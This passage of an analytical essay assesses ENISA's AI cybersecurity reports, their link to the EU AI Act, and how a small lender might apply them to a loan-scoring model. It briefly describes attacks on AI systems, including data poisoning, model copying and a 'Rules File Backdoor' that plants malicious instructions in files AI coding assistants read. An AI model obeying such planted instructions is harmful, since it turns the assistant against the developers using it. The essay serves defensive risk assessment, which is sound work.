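It is unclear whether lawmakers took the terms in Article 15(5) of the AI Act from ENISA. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, four months after ENISA's first report, and its draft already named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, but researchers had used the first two terms for years. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers ask the Commission to cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI, which shows that they recognised the agency's expertise but doesn't show where they got the terms.

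The article's date of application has changed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The later date applies to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

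### What ENISA published afterwards

ENISA reserved the right to update the 2021 report "from time to time", but it doesn't appear to have issued a revised edition of either report. It published new documents instead.

The *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) arranges security advice in three layers: general computer security, measures specific to AI, and measures specific to a sector. Most of the threats and controls in the two earlier reports would belong in the AI layer.

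According to the European Commission, the framework came with two use cases, one on diagnosis from medical images and one on forecasting electricity demand. Both follow ENISA's 2021 conclusion that the next step should be specific use cases and targeted risk assessments. ENISA has also published an analysis of standards for AI and a study of research needs, so a reader who wants its current view of AI security has to combine several documents.

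### Threats to AI in the annual Threat Landscape

ENISA's best-known publication is its yearly survey of cyber threats, the *ENISA Threat Landscape*. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page lists seven main types of threat from an older edition, none of them specific to AI systems. The two newest editions mostly group threats by who is behind them: criminals, state-linked groups, foreign groups that manipulate information, and hacktivists.

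Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. They describe AI as a tool for attackers, a lure (fake websites of popular AI services that spread malicious software) and a target. None of the section's 34 footnotes refers to ENISA's 2020 or 2021 report, although Malatras, who edited both, is among the colleagues thanked for their input.

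Three of their examples of AI as a target show how the 2021 categories would cope:

- Attackers used poisoned machine learning models on hosting sites to distribute software packages with hidden malicious code. ENISA's 2021 definition of poisoning requires a change in how the algorithm behaves. Here the danger is the code that arrives with the model, so "compromise of ML application components" fits better.
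- A technique called Rules File Backdoor puts malicious instructions into configuration files that AI coding assistants read. This is a form of prompt injection, which fits ENISA's definition of evasion only partly.
- A critical flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, let attackers run their own code from a distance. This is an ordinary software vulnerability, and ENISA's 2021 control on checking components covers it well.

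Boutemeur and colleagues add that, in the public evidence, people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. But that evidence is biased. They point out that service disruptions become visible at once, often because the attackers boast about them, while espionage can go unreported for more than four years. Someone who copies a model through its public interface has even less reason to announce it.

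The next edition (ENISA, 2026) came out on 22 September 2026 and covers the calendar year 2025. The two editions overlap by six months, so adding their incident counts would count some events twice. The new edition's table of contents has chapters on sectors, vulnerabilities and four kinds of attacker, but none on threats to AI systems.

AI applications do appear in it as targets. Attackers are interested in them because they may connect to sensitive files, passwords, browser sessions and programmers' tools, according to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). The concern here is that an AI application is a way into other systems, whereas in the 2021 report ENISA mostly asked how somebody could make a model give wrong answers or reveal secret information.

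In other recent work, ENISA treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Its July 2026 recommendations concern attacks that AI speeds up, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). Its latest biennial assessment describes criminals using AI for phishing, deepfakes and finding vulnerabilities, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog*. This emphasis reflects what ENISA observes, but it means the 2021 report is still the agency's most detailed list of attacks on models, nearly five years after publication.

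### A small lender with one model

ENISA names small and medium-sized companies among the readers of the 2021 report. Suppose one of them is a lender with 15 employees and a single loan-scoring model. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each made up of yes-or-no questions. The firm trained it on 6,000 past loans, runs it on rented cloud computers and employs one data scientist, who also handles security. To use ENISA's reports, she has to find the relevant entries, rank them, choose controls and check that they work.

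She finds random forests under supervised learning in the grid of algorithms, so she knows that label modification applies to her model. The grid doesn't help her rule out any of the other 12 threats and sub-threats. She can rule out one herself. Each tree makes a limited number of checks, so nobody can craft an application that takes the model much longer than usual to process.

The table of vulnerabilities has 63 lines, one of them a duplicate, which leaves 62 pairs of threat and weakness to consider. At ten minutes each, she needs a little over ten hours, which is reasonable even for a small firm. The reports help most at this step. Without them, she would probably have thought of stolen passwords but not of false labels or of a competitor copying the model through queries.

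Recording findings is harder, because ENISA doesn't number or code its threats or controls. In the 2020 report, one threat name can refer to as many as three rows. By contrast, "AC-6" in an audit refers to the control on least privilege in NIST 800-53. After a year or a change of data scientist, the firm may not be able to tell which ENISA entry an old note referred to.

ENISA leaves users to rank the weaknesses themselves, based on the context of the application. One shortcut would be to count how many threats each weakness contributes to, though the count depends on how ENISA divided its threats. Poor access management and outputs that reveal too much about the model would come first, with five each, and unreliable labelling would come near the bottom, with one. But for this firm, where a tired employee labels loans by hand, bad labels may be the most likely problem.

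The data scientist can make her own estimates instead. She might guess that a batch of wrong labels will cost €20,000 every two years, a compromised software library €150,000 every 20 years, and a copied model €5,000 every ten years. The average yearly losses are then €10,000, €7,500 and €500. Copying is clearly the least urgent, but the order of the first two depends on her guesses. If attackers compromised a library every ten years, the average yearly loss would be €15,000 and this threat would rank first.

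Records of real attacks could improve these guesses, but neither ENISA report collects them. The annual Threat Landscape isn't much help. In the 2026 edition, about 460 of 8,257 incidents (5.6%) were in finance and banking, but ENISA classes incidents by types such as denial of service and unauthorised access, not by whether somebody attacked a model. The firm could instead consult, for instance, ATLAS, a catalogue by MITRE, Microsoft and others that Kawamoto and colleagues describe as covering the techniques used at each stage of actual attacks.

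ENISA's tables make it quick to choose controls. A data scientist who looks up poor access management finds role-based access control, and can restrict who may edit the labels the same afternoon. But if each of the 37 controls took five days to introduce, one person would need 185 working days, most of a year, to introduce them all.

Nine of the 37 controls also rely on an organisation already having the relevant policy or process. For example, one is to make machine learning applications comply with the organisation's security policies, and another is to include them in its asset management. A bank can extend what it has, but the small lender may have no written policies and would need to write them first.

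Some of the technical examples don't suit a random forest either, because defensive distillation and detector subnetworks are for neural networks. Bagging, ENISA's example of a design that resists poisoning, seems to be already in place, since a random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data. The data scientist might therefore tick off this control without doing anything.

That would be a mistake. By default, each tree draws 6,000 records from the 6,000 available, with replacement, so some records come up several times and others not at all. The chance that a tree draws one particular record is

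1 − (1 − 1/6000)^6000 ≈ 63%

Most of the trees therefore train on any given false record. One false loan does little harm, because a tree tends to confine its effect to similar applicants. But if an attacker inserts 60 false loans, practically every tree will train on some of them. If each tree drew only 60 records, about 45% of the trees would train on a false loan, so a narrow majority would have clean data. However, trees trained on so few loans would be much cruder. ENISA mentions neither the sample size nor this trade-off.

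If the firm lends to individuals and built the model itself, it will have to meet Article 15(5) of the AI Act from 2 December 2027, which requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It can use ENISA's list to show which attacks it considered, but it has to justify its choice of controls on its own.

ENISA advises organisations to run security audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, before an application goes into use. It doesn't specify what a test of a model should include or what result would be good enough.

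The data scientist could test the firm's usual checks by copying the training data, switching 60 labels at random and asking a colleague to run the checks without knowing which labels changed. If the colleague finds 45, the checks catch about 75% of random errors. The data scientist should then repeat the test with all 60 changes on loans to self-employed people, because an attacker would not choose at random. Neither test requires special software, and ENISA could have suggested similar tests for many of its controls.

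ENISA sensibly tells organisations to keep checking for new attacks and defences after the first round of work. But the firm can't rely on the two reports for news of them, so its only data scientist would have to follow the research herself.

### The case for the format

Despite these limits, the reports have advantages that a more detailed tool might lack. Both are free, and anyone may reproduce the 2021 report if they name the source. ISO sells its standards, but a company that hasn't bought them can at least read ENISA's examples based on them. ENISA sells no security products, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate a threat.

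The lists are neutral between sectors, so a hospital, a lender and an electricity company can start from the same 13 threats, and a supplier that serves all three can use the same terms with each. The drawback of this neutrality is that the lists are not ranked.

The strongest argument for the taxonomy's usability is its link to ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53, which many security teams already use. ENISA deliberately combined ordinary controls with those specific to machine learning, because the latter alone would give "a partial picture" of the work needed. A company that already has access rules, backups and supplier contracts can extend them to a model without setting up a separate programme, and its auditors will recognise most of the measures. The link is less useful at first to a small firm without such a system, but it does show the firm which ordinary measures to start with. Restricting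 access to the loan records, for example, protects them even if no one attacks the model.
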